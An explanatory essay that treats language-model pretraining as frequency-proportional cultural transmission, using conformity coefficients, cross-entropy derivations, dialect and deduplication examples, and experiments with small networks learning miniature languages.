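# Maximum-likelihood pretraining as frequency-proportional rather than conformist transmission

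## Conformist copying, proportional copying and how a language model is trained

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas, words, techniques and habits spread and change as people learn them from one another. Much of its theory concerns copying rules, which relate a learner's chance of adopting a behaviour to how many others show it. Suppose a behaviour has two competing forms, or variants, A and B, and 60% of the people a learner observes (the demonstrators) do A. A proportional learner does A 60% of the time. A conformist learner does A more often, and an anticonformist learner does it less often.

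A large language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, also acquires its habits from people, by learning from what they have written. Its training text contains both "colour" and "color", as well as rival answers to many questions, and each variant has some share of the total. Maximum-likelihood training, the standard first stage in building such a model, pushes it to reproduce those shares without enlarging the bigger ones. Real models depart from this in various ways, which can be described with terms from the study of human culture.

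### Following a majority and exaggerating it

Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, use the same 60% example for a whole population. If nothing else interferes, proportional copying leaves the behaviour at 60% in the next generation, while conformist copying raises it to, say, 65%. Proportional copying, which the field calls unbiased transmission, doesn't require learners to know which behaviour is common. They can simply imitate one randomly chosen person, because the chance of picking someone who does A equals the proportion of people who do A.

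An unbiased learner in this example still sides with the majority more often than not. Social psychologists would probably call this conformity, as *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* points out, but students of cultural evolution do not. They would use the term here only if the learner sided with the majority more than 60% of the time. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007), in *Conformists and Mavericks*, define conformity as an "exaggerated" tendency to follow the majority, because only learners who over-respond to the majority make it grow. Such learners move a population towards uniformity, while a population of unbiased learners has no tendency to move either way.

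Solomon Asch's famous experiments of the 1950s do not count as evidence of conformist copying under the stricter definition. Each subject judged the length of lines after a group of confederates had unanimously given the same wrong answer, and some subjects went along with the group. Efferson and colleagues plotted Asch's results against the confederates' share of the group, which ran from one half to fifteen sixteenths. Every point fell outside the conformist region because subjects gave the wrong answer less often than the confederates' share. Efferson and colleagues do not conclude that the subjects were anticonformists. The subjects could see the right answer, which made them less likely to copy the group, and the design cannot separate this effect from the group's influence.

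### The conformity coefficient

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson put a number on the strength of conformity in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. Their simplest model gives each learner three demonstrators, drawn at random from a population in which a fraction p does A. Three is the smallest number that can produce a majority with a dissenter. *Model 5*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, lists the possible cases. Grouped by the number of demonstrators who do A, they are:

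| Demonstrators doing A | Chance of drawing such a trio | Probability that the learner adopts A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1−p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1−p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 | (1−p)³ | 0 |

The conformity coefficient D is the boost a two-to-one majority receives, and the minority pays for it with an equal penalty. To find the share of A among the learners, written p', multiply the second and third columns row by row and add the products:

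p' = p³ + 3p²(1−p)(2/3 + D/3) + 3p(1−p)²(1/3 − D/3)

The terms without D come to p³ + 2p²(1−p) + p(1−p)², which is p times the square of p + (1−p), and therefore just p. The terms with D come to D[p²(1−p) − p(1−p)²], or Dp(1−p)(2p−1). So

p' = p + Dp(1−p)(2p−1).

With p = 0.6 and D = 1 this gives 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.648. A direct count gives the same result. At D = 1 the learner always adopts the trio's majority variant, and a trio drawn from a population with 60% A has an A majority with probability 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. With D = 0 the second term vanishes and the learner is unbiased. *On randomly changing conformity bias in cultural transmission* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2021) gives the permitted range as −2 < D < 1, with negative values for anticonformity. At D = −1 the 60% variant falls to 55.2%. Even with D close to −2 it stays just above 50%, so anticonformity in this model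 shrinks a majority but never reverses it.

When D is positive, the more common variant rises to 100% over generations. Starting from 60% with D = 1, it passes 97% in five generations. When D is negative, any mixture moves towards an even split, and when D = 0, the mixture changes only by chance.

### Transmission curves

A transmission curve plots the learner's share of a variant against that variant's share among the demonstrators. An unbiased learner's curve is the diagonal. A conformist's curve is S-shaped, lying below the diagonal while the variant is in the minority, crossing it at one half, and lying above it after that. An anticonformist's curve also crosses the diagonal at one half, but it lies above the diagonal before that point and below it afterwards.

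A learner with a content bias favours a variant for what it is, however common it is. *Formalising prestige bias* gives the example of someone who picks larger tennis rackets regardless of who owns them. In an extreme case described by Efferson and colleagues, everyone chooses one option with probability 0.8 at every frequency, so the curve is a horizontal line. Learners with a milder content bias still respond somewhat to frequency. Smaldino, Aplin and Farine (2018), in *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission*, model learners who always switch to their preferred variant when they meet it, but switch away from it with a lower probability q. If everyone prefers A, their formula simplifies to p' = p + p(1−p)(1−q), which lies above the diagonal everywhere between 0 and 1. The values below take q = 0.2.

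| Share of A among demonstrators | Unbiased | Conformist, D = 1 | Anticonformist, D = −1 | Content bias for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.104 | 0.296 | 0.328 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.448 | 0.592 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.792 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.704 | 0.928 |

An observer who saw only the last two rows could mistake the content bias for strong conformity. The rows for 0.2 and 0.4 distinguish the two, because conformity would have lowered A's frequency there. A test for conformity therefore has to observe the same variant at both low and high frequencies.

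*Conformity in mate choice* objects that Boyd and Richerson's equation covers only a small fraction of the possible S-shaped curves and cannot be steep near one half. Its slope there is 1 + D/2, so at most 1.5, and it never raises a variant's frequency by more than about ten percentage points. *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) illustrates conformity with a learner who has a 90% chance of copying what 60% of people do, which no permitted value of D can produce. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a more flexible rule, in which the probability of A is p^f / (p^f + (1−p)^f). An exponent f of 1 gives unbiased copying, an exponent of 2 turns 60% into about 69%, and reaching 90% requires an exponent of roughly 5.4. Temperature, a setting that adjusts how a language model's output is drawn, has the same algebraic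 form.

The crossing point also moves when more than two variants compete. In *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022) derive p_i' = p_i + Dp_i(p_i − Σp_j²) for three demonstrators and any number of variants, where the sum runs over the squared shares of all variants. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the sum is 0.34, so conformist learning increases the share of the 40% variant even though most demonstrators use other variants. This matters for text because a slot in a sentence often has many possible fillers, none with a majority.

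### S-shaped curves as evidence

The cleanest way to measure a transmission curve is to control what each learner sees. Efferson and colleagues did this with 70 students in Zürich, who chose repeatedly between two technologies, "red" and "blue", one of which paid more on average. Thirty students, in groups of five, learned from their own payoffs. The other 40 never saw a payoff during the game and knew only how many of a group of five had picked each colour. Afterwards, 28 of these social learners said they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices fitted a D of about 0.38. The other 12 barely responded to the counts. A single average D would have described neither group well, and the best-fitting analysis used a separate D for each person.

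Field researchers rarely have this control, and many have inferred conformity from an S-shaped curve for a whole population. Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) warned against this inference in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*. They simulated populations of 100 individuals under ten copying rules and checked whether an S or a straight line fitted the resulting curve better. Two rules without conformity produced an S. Under one, everybody copied at random from the same five demonstrators. Such a small group soon becomes more uniform than the whole population, so the variant most common among the demonstrators spreads faster than its frequency in the population would predict. Under the other rule, individuals preferred one variant.

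Smaldino and colleagues reran the simulations and disputed much of this. They found that the S from variant preference was two straight lines joined end to end. Every run began with an even split and the preferred variant then rose, so the data above one half came from runs in which A was preferred and the data below one half from runs in which B was. The S disappeared when they varied the starting frequencies. The effect of the five demonstrators persisted only in small populations with very few demonstrators. In their *Reply to ‘Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission’* (2018), Acerbi and colleagues accepted that pooling the runs had helped to create the first S, but replied that real experiments pool their results in the same way.

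After this exchange, the general warning still holds, but in fewer circumstances. The exchange also points to a hazard in studying language models. A researcher might collect a thousand pairs of competing spellings and plot the model's preference in each pair against the frequencies in its training text. If the model favours some spellings because of their content, and those spellings happen to be the common ones, the pooled points can form an S-shaped curve even though the model has no general tendency to exaggerate majorities. The researcher can avoid this problem by changing the share of a single variant in the training text and training the model again.

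### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a language model. It uses a corpus, a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For current models, the corpus contains trillions of tokens. At each position in the corpus, the model receives the preceding tokens, called the context, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The sky was a strange", it might give "color" 0.3, "colour" 0.2, "shade" 0.1, and spread the remaining 0.4 over thousands of alternatives.

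The training program then looks up which token came next and computes a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that token. The loss is 0.51 for a probability of 0.6, 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, and zero for a probability of 1. The average loss over the corpus is the cross-entropy. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. The parameters with the lowest cross-entropy are also the ones that make the corpus as a whole most probable, which is why the method is called maximum likelihood. If a context occurs many times with different continuations, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the proportions of those continuations.

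A single continuation is chosen only when someone uses the model to generate text, not during training. In plain sampling, a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats. A token with probability 0.3 in a given context is drawn about three times in ten.

### The model as a cultural learner

In the terms of cultural evolution, the model is the learner, the corpus is its set of demonstrators, and the probability the model gives a variant is that variant's adoption rate. A model's transmission curve plots this probability against the variant's share of the corpus. D can describe any single point on the curve. If 60% of the relevant passages have "color" and the model gives "color" 62% of the probability it divides between "color" and "colour", the increase is 0.02. Full conformity would add 0.048, so D is about 0.42 (0.02/0.048).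 If the model instead gave "color" 90%, D would be above 6, far outside the permitted range, and the exponent f would be the better measure.

The correspondence is loose in several places, including sample size. A person in Boyd and Richerson's model sees three demonstrators, while a language model trains on the writing of millions of people. Sample size does not affect the average outcome for an unbiased learner, but it matters a great deal for a conformist, because a large sample almost always has the same majority as the population. If 60% of the population does A, a learner who adopts the majority of a sample picks A with probability 0.648 for a sample of three, about 0.68 for five, about 0.79 for fifteen and practically 1 for millions. A model that adopted corpus majorities would therefore lose the 40% variant altogether, and its transmission curve would be a step instead of the gentle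 S in textbooks.

A person may also settle on one variant, whereas a model keeps a probability for each. If sixty people always write "color" and forty always write "colour", the population is split 60:40, although each person's habit is fixed. A single model can hold the same 60:40 split and sample from it each time it writes the word. This makes the model easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can read its adoption rate directly instead of inferring it from many individuals. But the split has to be measured within a particular context. A model that has learned to write "colour" after British text and "color" after American text may be nearly certain in each case and still produce a mixture overall. Comparing that near-certainty with the frequencies of the whole corpus would make the model look strongly conformist, when it may be copying each kind of source in exact proportion.

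Finally, pretraining weights a variant by how often it occurs, not by how many people use it. van Leeuwen, Acerbi and colleagues (2016), in *A reappreciation of ‘conformity’*, argue that for animals the majority of individuals and the majority of observed behaviours should be treated separately, since it may matter whether one individual cries wolf ten times or ten individuals do so once. Cross-entropy training sums the loss over tokens, so a writer who uses a spelling ten times counts ten times as much as a writer who uses it once, and a page that appears in the corpus fifty times counts as much as fifty pages. Developers also repeat some sources more often than others during training. The share on the horizontal axis must therefore be the variant's share of the text used in training, including repeats, which can differ considerably from the share of that text's writers who use the variant.

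## Why minimising cross-entropy reproduces the proportions in the corpus

Take a context that occurs many times in the training text. Let p_i be the share of those occurrences in which token i comes next, and q_i the probability that the model gives token i. The average loss in this context is

L = −Σ p_i ln q_i.

Adding and subtracting Σ p_i ln p_i splits the loss into two parts:

L = −Σ p_i ln p_i + Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i).

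The first sum is the entropy of the corpus in this context, H(p). It measures how varied the continuations are, and training cannot change it because it does not contain q. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between corpus and model, which measures how badly they match. It is called the forward KL divergence because it averages over what the corpus contains, while the reverse divergence averages over what the model produces. Minimising cross-entropy therefore means minimising the forward KL divergence.

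This divergence cannot be negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only at x = 1. Putting x = q_i / p_i and averaging over the tokens that occur gives

Σ p_i ln(q_i / p_i) ≤ Σ (q_i − p_i) ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is the negative of the divergence, so the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only if q_i = p_i for every token. The minimum loss is therefore H(p), which the model reaches only by giving each continuation a probability equal to its share of the corpus.

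Prescher, in *A Tutorial on the Expectation-Maximization Algorithm*, states the general result that if a model can represent the relative frequencies in its corpus, those frequencies are its unique maximum-likelihood estimate. If it cannot, maximum likelihood selects the available distribution with the smallest forward divergence from those frequencies. In one of Prescher's exercises, the corpus contains two *a*'s, three *b*'s and five *c*'s. An unrestricted model assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that must give *a* a probability of 0.5 does best by dividing the other half between *b* and *c* in their corpus ratio of 3:5.

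The n-gram model, the oldest kind of statistical language model, predicts each word from the few words before it. Its maximum-likelihood estimates are the n-gram frequencies in the corpus, as *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) notes, so it reaches the optimum by counting and dividing. A neural network has no table of counts and approaches the same optimum through many small adjustments. The derivation also covers supervised fine-tuning, a later stage that applies the same loss to selected examples of good answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) treats pretraining and fine-tuning together for this reason. After fine-tuning, though, the relevant proportions are those in the selected examples.

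### A 70/30 split

Suppose variant A fills a slot in 70% of cases and variant B in 30%. The table gives the average loss in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for several probabilities the model could assign to A.

| Probability of A | Copying rule | Loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | Even split | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.616 | Anticonformist, D = −1 | 0.626 | 0.015 |
| 0.700 | Proportional | 0.611 | 0 |
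| 0.784 | Conformist, D = 1 | 0.630 | 0.019 |
| 0.900 | Stronger than D allows | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1.000 | Always the majority | Infinite | Infinite |

Conformity at the full strength of Boyd and Richerson's model raises the loss by only 0.019 nats per choice, or about 3%. Close to the minimum, the excess loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so training only weakly penalises a slight exaggeration of the majority's share, and other influences on training could sustain one. The excess still adds up over a corpus. Across 1,000 occurrences, the proportional model makes the observed text more than 200 million times as probable as the conformist model does.

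Maximum likelihood prevents a model from dropping a minority variant altogether. As the last row shows, a model that gave B zero probability would incur an infinite loss the first time B appeared.

### How training corrects an exaggerated majority

A language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. *Explicit Word Density Estimation for Language Modelling* (2024) writes out the resulting loss for a single occurrence as minus the score of the token that came next, plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. Its derivative with respect to the score of token i is q_i − 1 if token i came next, and q_i if another token did. Averaged over all occurrences of the context, this becomes

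∂L/∂(score of i) = q_i − p_i,

the model's probability minus the corpus share. Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss, so it lowers the score of any variant the model over-produces and raises the score of any it under-produces.

With the 70/30 split, suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9. Each occurrence of A then pushes A's score up in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, a push that shrinks as A's probability rises. Each occurrence of B pushes A's score down in proportion to 0.9. Weighted by frequency, the upward push is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the downward push is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so A's probability falls. The two balance only when it reaches 0.7.

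Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so their one observed continuation has a share of 100%. A model that matched every such share would have memorised the text. In practice, a network uses the same parameters in many contexts. Suppose one parameter raises the score of "color" in every passage that looks American. The gradient for that parameter reaches zero when the model's average probability of "color" over those passages equals the word's actual frequency there. Prescher gives a theorem of this kind for exponential models, whose probabilities come from exponentiated sums of weighted features. At the maximum-likelihood estimate, the model's average for each feature equals the corpus's average. Proportional copying can therefore hold across a class of similar contexts even if the model fits no individual context exactly.

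A general tendency to exaggerate majorities would be particularly easy for training to remove. The flexible conformity rule raises every probability to a power f and rescales the results to sum to one. Applying it to a model's probabilities q gives a loss of −fΣ p_i ln q_i + ln Σ q_i^f. At f = 1, the derivative of this loss with respect to f is L − H(q), the model's original loss minus its entropy. For the conformist that gives A a probability of 0.784, the loss is 0.630 and the entropy is 0.522, so the derivative is positive and a slightly smaller f would reduce the loss.

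A language model can make this change by shrinking the weights of its final layer, which scales all the scores together. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, use this fact to prove that when training has settled, a model's average entropy equals its average loss on the training data. They found that the prediction held closely at several sizes of OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and that the Pythia family gave the same result. A model that exaggerated majorities everywhere would have had an entropy below its loss. The test uses averages, so it cannot rule out exaggeration in some contexts offset by excessive caution in others.

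Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply similar reasoning to whole strings of text. They take all the strings to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor, and then rescale the whole distribution to sum to one. The derivative of the loss with respect to this factor equals in size the gap between the model's total probability for those strings and the corpus's total. If there is a gap, adjusting the factor would lower the loss. This is the sort of "easy win" that Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, expect training to find. The argument requires only that the model can make this adjustment, whereas the full theorem requires that it can match the corpus everywhere.

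### Learners scored on right and wrong guesses

Under a different scoring rule, which gives one point for each correct guess of the next variant, the best policy for the same 70/30 data is always to name A. A learner that names A with probability g expects 0.7g + 0.3(1 − g) = 0.3 + 0.4g points per guess. This increases linearly with g, so it is highest at g = 1. Always naming A scores 70%, while naming it 70% of the time scores 58%.

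Psychologists have studied this task for decades because people often match the probabilities, even though matching earns them fewer points. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) had adults choose among two or three shapes, one of which earned a reward on 70% of trials. Participants picked it about 70% of the time in the first 60 of 240 trials, and significantly more often by the midpoint. Guinea baboons, working for food in a similar task, tended towards always choosing the best option. Saldana and colleagues call choices between matching and always picking the best option "over-matching". If we treat the reward rate as a variant's frequency, over-matching corresponds to conformist copying.

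A language model's pretraining loss depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, not on whether its top guess was correct. Because the logarithm is curved, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, which matches A's share of the corpus. If training rewarded the probability itself, the expected reward would again be 0.3 + 0.4q, and the model would learn to put all its probability on A. Squared error between the probability and the outcome also has its minimum at 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the true probabilities give the best expected score.

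If the variants are answers to a factual question and 30% of the passages that address it give a wrong answer, a proportional learner gives that answer 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the training text as one cause of models' false statements. A learner scored on correct guesses would always give the majority answer, so it would avoid the error when the majority is right but always repeat it when the majority is wrong. Most of the prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Unlike pretraining, tuning a model for such benchmarks therefore rewards its single best guess.

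### Many writers

A corpus has many authors, with different habits. Let source s supply a fraction w_s of the occurrences and use variant i with frequency p_i^s. The average loss over all the sources is

Σ_s w_s (−Σ_i p_i^s ln q_i) = −Σ_i (Σ_s w_s p_i^s) ln q_i.

The right-hand side is the loss for a single imaginary author whose frequencies are the weighted average of everyone's. By the earlier proof, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals this average, which is called the mixture distribution. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this result in its study of chess-playing models. It assumes that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any function, and that each of k experts is equally likely to supply the answer to any input. The learner's best distribution is then the unweighted average of the experts' distributions.

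If three writers contribute equal amounts of text and use A rather than B 100%, 80% and 30% of the time, the mixture gives A a probability of 0.7, which matches none of their individual rates. A conformist learner would instead let the overall majority for A override the writer who prefers B.

If a model cannot distinguish the writers, its lowest possible loss is 0.611 nats per choice, which it reaches by predicting the mixture. A model that could identify the writer could match each writer's habits separately, at an average loss of 0.370 nats. Any clue to a writer's identity can therefore reduce the loss, by up to 0.24 nats, and training favours models that use such clues.

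### Conditioning on context

The clues lie in the context. Let v be a variant, c the preceding text and s a source. The distribution that minimises the loss is

p(v | c) = Σ_s p(s | c) p(v | s, c).

The model should compute how likely each source is given the text so far, predict what each would write next, and average those predictions, weighted by how likely each source is. It need not carry out these steps explicitly, because any computation that gives the same averaged prediction has the same loss.

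Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, show that when a network trains on sequences from many randomly chosen sources, its excess loss over the best predictor that does not know the source is exactly the KL divergence between the Bayesian mixture and the network's distribution. This excess is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The argument is not specific to recent language models, and Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already put such training in a Bayesian framework in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*.

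*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) tests how closely small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, approach this ideal. In one experiment, each training sequence came from one of two equally likely coins, which landed "one" 20% or 80% of the time. Before any toss, the correct prediction is 0.5. After a single "one", the probability of having the 80% coin rises to 0.8, so the correct prediction for the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Considering only these two coins, rather than every possible bias, should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions (a bit is about 0.69 nats). A transformer trained on the two coins saved 2.293 bits over one trained on all biases. In a harder experiment, the sequences came from three families of sources and were unlabelled. After four tokens, the extra loss of four-layer transformers relative to the exact Bayesian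 mixture was 0.0052 bits in one training run and 0.0025 in another. Feder and Urbanke could compute the correct predictions for these artificial sources, but nobody can do so for ordinary text.

The coin example also shows that a proportional learner matches how often each continuation follows the prompt in the training data, rather than the frequencies within the prompt itself. After a prompt of a single "one", the correct probability for another "one" is 0.68, the rate at which a second "one" follows in the training data, even though "one" makes up 100% of the prompt.

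### A corpus with two dialects

An invented corpus shows how conditioning affects a measured transmission curve. It has 10,000 passages in which either "color" or "colour" could appear, 7,000 of them American and 3,000 British. American passages use "color" 97% of the time and British passages 7%, so the overall share of "color" is 70%. Some passages mention a season just before the word. "Fall" is a strong sign of an American writer, whereas "autumn" appears equally often in the American and British passages. Within each dialect, the season word is unrelated to the spelling.

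| Clue in the context | American passages | British passages | Chance of a British source | Share of "color" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fall" | 2,100 | 100 | 4.5% | 92.9% |
| "autumn" | 1,400 | 1,400 | 50% | 52% |
| Neither | 3,500 | 1,500 | 30% | 70% |

The formula gives the values in the last column, such as 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.52 for "autumn". A model at the lowest possible loss gives "color" exactly these probabilities, so it is proportional in each context.

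How often the model writes "color" overall depends on the prompts. If the prompts have the same mix of contexts as the corpus, it writes "color" 70% of the time. If 80% of prompts mention "fall", 5% mention "autumn" and 15% mention neither, that share rises to about 87%. If the figures for "fall" and "autumn" are swapped, it drops to 57%. A researcher who compared the last two results with the corpus share of 70% would calculate a D of about 2.1 and −1.6 respectively. The same model would appear to be an impossibly strong conformist and a strong anticonformist, although it had reproduced the corpus proportions in every context.

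The model's own words also become part of the context. Suppose it begins a passage with neither season word and writes "colour", as it will 30% of the time. If each writer chooses a spelling afresh at every use, this raises the probability of a British source from 30% to 93%, and the probability of "color" at the next opportunity falls to about 13%. Each passage will therefore be fairly consistent in its spelling, while the set of passages keeps the 70/30 split. An experimenter measuring that split has to sample many separate passages, because one long passage would mostly show which dialect the model started in.

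### What counts as an occurrence

The proof concerns each variant's share of occurrences in the text as the training program receives it. In principle, it also covers variants that span more than one token. The probability of a two-token variant is the probability of its first token times the probability of its second given the first, so if both match the corpus, their product does too.

Copies matter much more, because they inflate the share of whatever variants they contain. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four standard datasets for repeated text. Near-duplicates made up 0.4% of the examples in a Wikipedia dataset, 3% in C4, a large web corpus, and almost 14% in RealNews, a news dataset. One 61-word advertising passage appeared 61,036 times in C4. Much of the repeated material was computer-generated, and in the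 news collections the same article often appeared on several sites. Models sometimes reproduce the repeated strings word for word.

Developers usually remove most copies before training, which changes the shares again. Suppose 100 passages contain a disputed claim, 70 in version A and 30 in version B, but 50 of the 70 are copies of one press release. A model trained on all 100 learns to give A a probability of 70%. If the developers keep only one copy of the press release, 21 passages have A and 30 have B, so A's share drops to 41% and A becomes the minority version. If B had been the version with many copies, removing them would have increased A's majority.

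Many developers now choose something between keeping every copy of a document and keeping one. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a model with an openly documented corpus, describes removing duplicate web pages and then repeating each surviving document according to how many copies it had. A document with 2 to 5 copies counts three times, one with up to 100 copies five times, one with up to 1,000 eight times, and anything more common ten times. Under these weights the press release would count five times, and A's share would be 45%. The rule greatly reduces the influence of very common documents, though it gives a document with exactly two copies slightly more weight than before.

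Other recipes weight documents differently. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, weights documents in proportion to their number of copies, with a cap for very large groups, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers many languages, warns that the most heavily copied documents are generally of lower quality. It sets the weights partly by how often documents with a given number of copies fail quality filters. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) argues for recording a document's natural frequency and using it explicitly when sampling training text.

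These choices are mostly made to improve the model, not to record accurately how common each variant is. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that keeping a variable number of copies of repeated passages gave an average score of about 52.9 on eight benchmarks, against 52.1 for keeping one copy. The higher score is a reason to prefer the first method, but it does not show which version of the press-release corpus gives the "true" share of A. That depends on whether fifty sites that reprint a text should count as fifty endorsements or one.

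Quality filters can change the proportions in a corpus even when it contains no duplicates. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of passages in a majority dialect and 60% of those in a minority dialect. A 70/30 split becomes 63 to 18, so the majority's share rises to 78%, almost exactly what full conformity (D = 1) would have produced. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often under-represented in open training corpora, and that C4's blocked-word list removes a disproportionate amount of it.

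Such a filter has a content bias, because it would also raise the favoured dialect from 30% to 39%, whereas conformity would reduce it. This bias arises before learning begins. A model that trains on the filtered text and gives the favoured dialect 78% is still a proportional learner, and would look conformist only if compared with the unfiltered text.

Repeating some parts of the corpus more than others during training has a similar effect. Suppose web pages make up 90% of a corpus and use A 75% of the time, while an encyclopedia makes up the other 10% and uses A 25% of the time. A's overall share is 70%. If the developers go through the encyclopedia three times for each pass over the web pages, A's share falls to 62.5%. Going through the whole corpus twice leaves every share unchanged.

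### Conditions for an exact match

Exact proportional copying depends on having enough data, because a corpus is a sample of what people write. If writers use A 70% of the time and a type of context appears only ten times, the chance of seeing exactly seven A's is 27%. A learner that matched the corpus perfectly would copy any sampling error along with the writers' habits.

The model must also be able to represent the proportions in the corpus. If it cannot, minimising cross-entropy favours the closest distribution the model can represent, as measured by forward KL divergence. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, includes this case in a theorem about learners that inherit the statistics of public text. Training must also reach the lowest loss available, although developers commonly stop earlier to save computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the main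 reasons why large models may fall short of the Bayesian ideal are limited data, limited expressive power, imperfect optimisation and prompts unlike anything in training.

The result describes the model's probabilities, which become output shares only if a program samples from them unchanged, at a temperature of 1. Even then, long outputs can drift, because the model is trained on real text but has to continue its own text when generating, so small errors can accumulate. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which the entropy of generated text matched the loss in the first steps and then rose as the text grew longer. Measuring a single choice directly after a human-written prompt avoids this problem.

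## Measurements of whether trained models match the frequencies they saw

The most direct test of proportional copying would be to train five models from scratch, each with a different share of the variant in its training text, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Plotting the probability each model gives the variant against the variant's share would show the transmission curve. Training a large model five times is expensive, so researchers have mostly run parts of this test, either with small networks and artificial data or with finished models whose training text they can only estimate.

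Researchers need an uneven split in the training data to detect conformity. The proportional, conformist and anticonformist curves cross at one half, so a model that reproduces a 50/50 split could be following any of the three. An even split can still reveal content bias.

### Miniature languages

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023), in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*, taught small neural networks two invented languages. Each sentence described one character doing something to another, as in "Tom chases Jerry". The subject always came before the object in the fixed-order language, but came after it in half of the sentences in the flexible-order language. Both languages added a marker word after a random two-thirds of the objects. In the flexible-order language, only this marker showed which character was the object.

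The speaking networks learned by minimising cross-entropy on pairs of meanings and sentences. The researchers generated a new sentence for each meaning after every pass through the data, which kept the networks from memorising one order per meaning. They held back a third of the 720 meanings for testing. Averaged over 20 training runs, the networks' word orders matched the 50/50 split within a few passes and stayed there. Marker use also stayed close to 66.7%, although it was slightly higher in the fixed-order language.

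Only the marker result can test for conformity, because the word orders were evenly split. Full conformity (D = 1) would have raised marker use from 66.7% to 74.1%. But Lian and colleagues state that the networks generated test sentences by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. A network that gave the marker a probability of two-thirds after every object would have marked every object. An overall rate of about two-thirds therefore implies that the networks gave the marker a high probability for some meanings and a low one for others, so they matched the language's proportions overall but not for each meaning.

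Next, the researchers paired each speaker with a listening network and trained both by reinforcement learning. Instead of comparing output with example sentences, this training gave a higher reward when the listener assigned the intended meaning a higher probability. The speakers' output soon moved away from the original proportions. Speakers of the fixed-order language steadily dropped the marker, which was redundant there. Speakers of the flexible language came to use object-first sentences about twice as often as subject-first ones, while their marker use settled at around 55%. The listeners' success on new meanings rose from 38.7% to 61.5%.

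Conformity cannot explain the new word order, since neither order began with a majority. Fourteen of the 20 pairs moved towards object-first sentences, two moved the other way and four had no clear preference. If each of the 16 pairs that moved had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time. The networks therefore probably had some content bias towards the object-first order, which appeared only under the communication reward.

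The design follows a 2017 experiment by Maryia Fedzechkina, Elissa Newport and Florian Jaeger, who taught similar languages to two groups of 20 people over three days. Both groups reproduced the word-order proportions of their language but changed the marking. Learners of the fixed-order language used the marker less and less, and significantly less than learners of the flexible language. Unlike the networks, people made these changes during ordinary learning, without a separate reward for being understood. Their changes also depended on how useful the marker was, so they are not evidence of conformity either.

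Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, followed variants through chains of networks. Each trained network generated sentences by sampling from its own probabilities, and a new network learned from those sentences. The first network's training text contained equal numbers of three sentence types: fixed order with markers, fixed order without markers, and free order with markers. The mix remained fairly stable for 20 generations, apart from a growing number of sentences that fitted none of the types.

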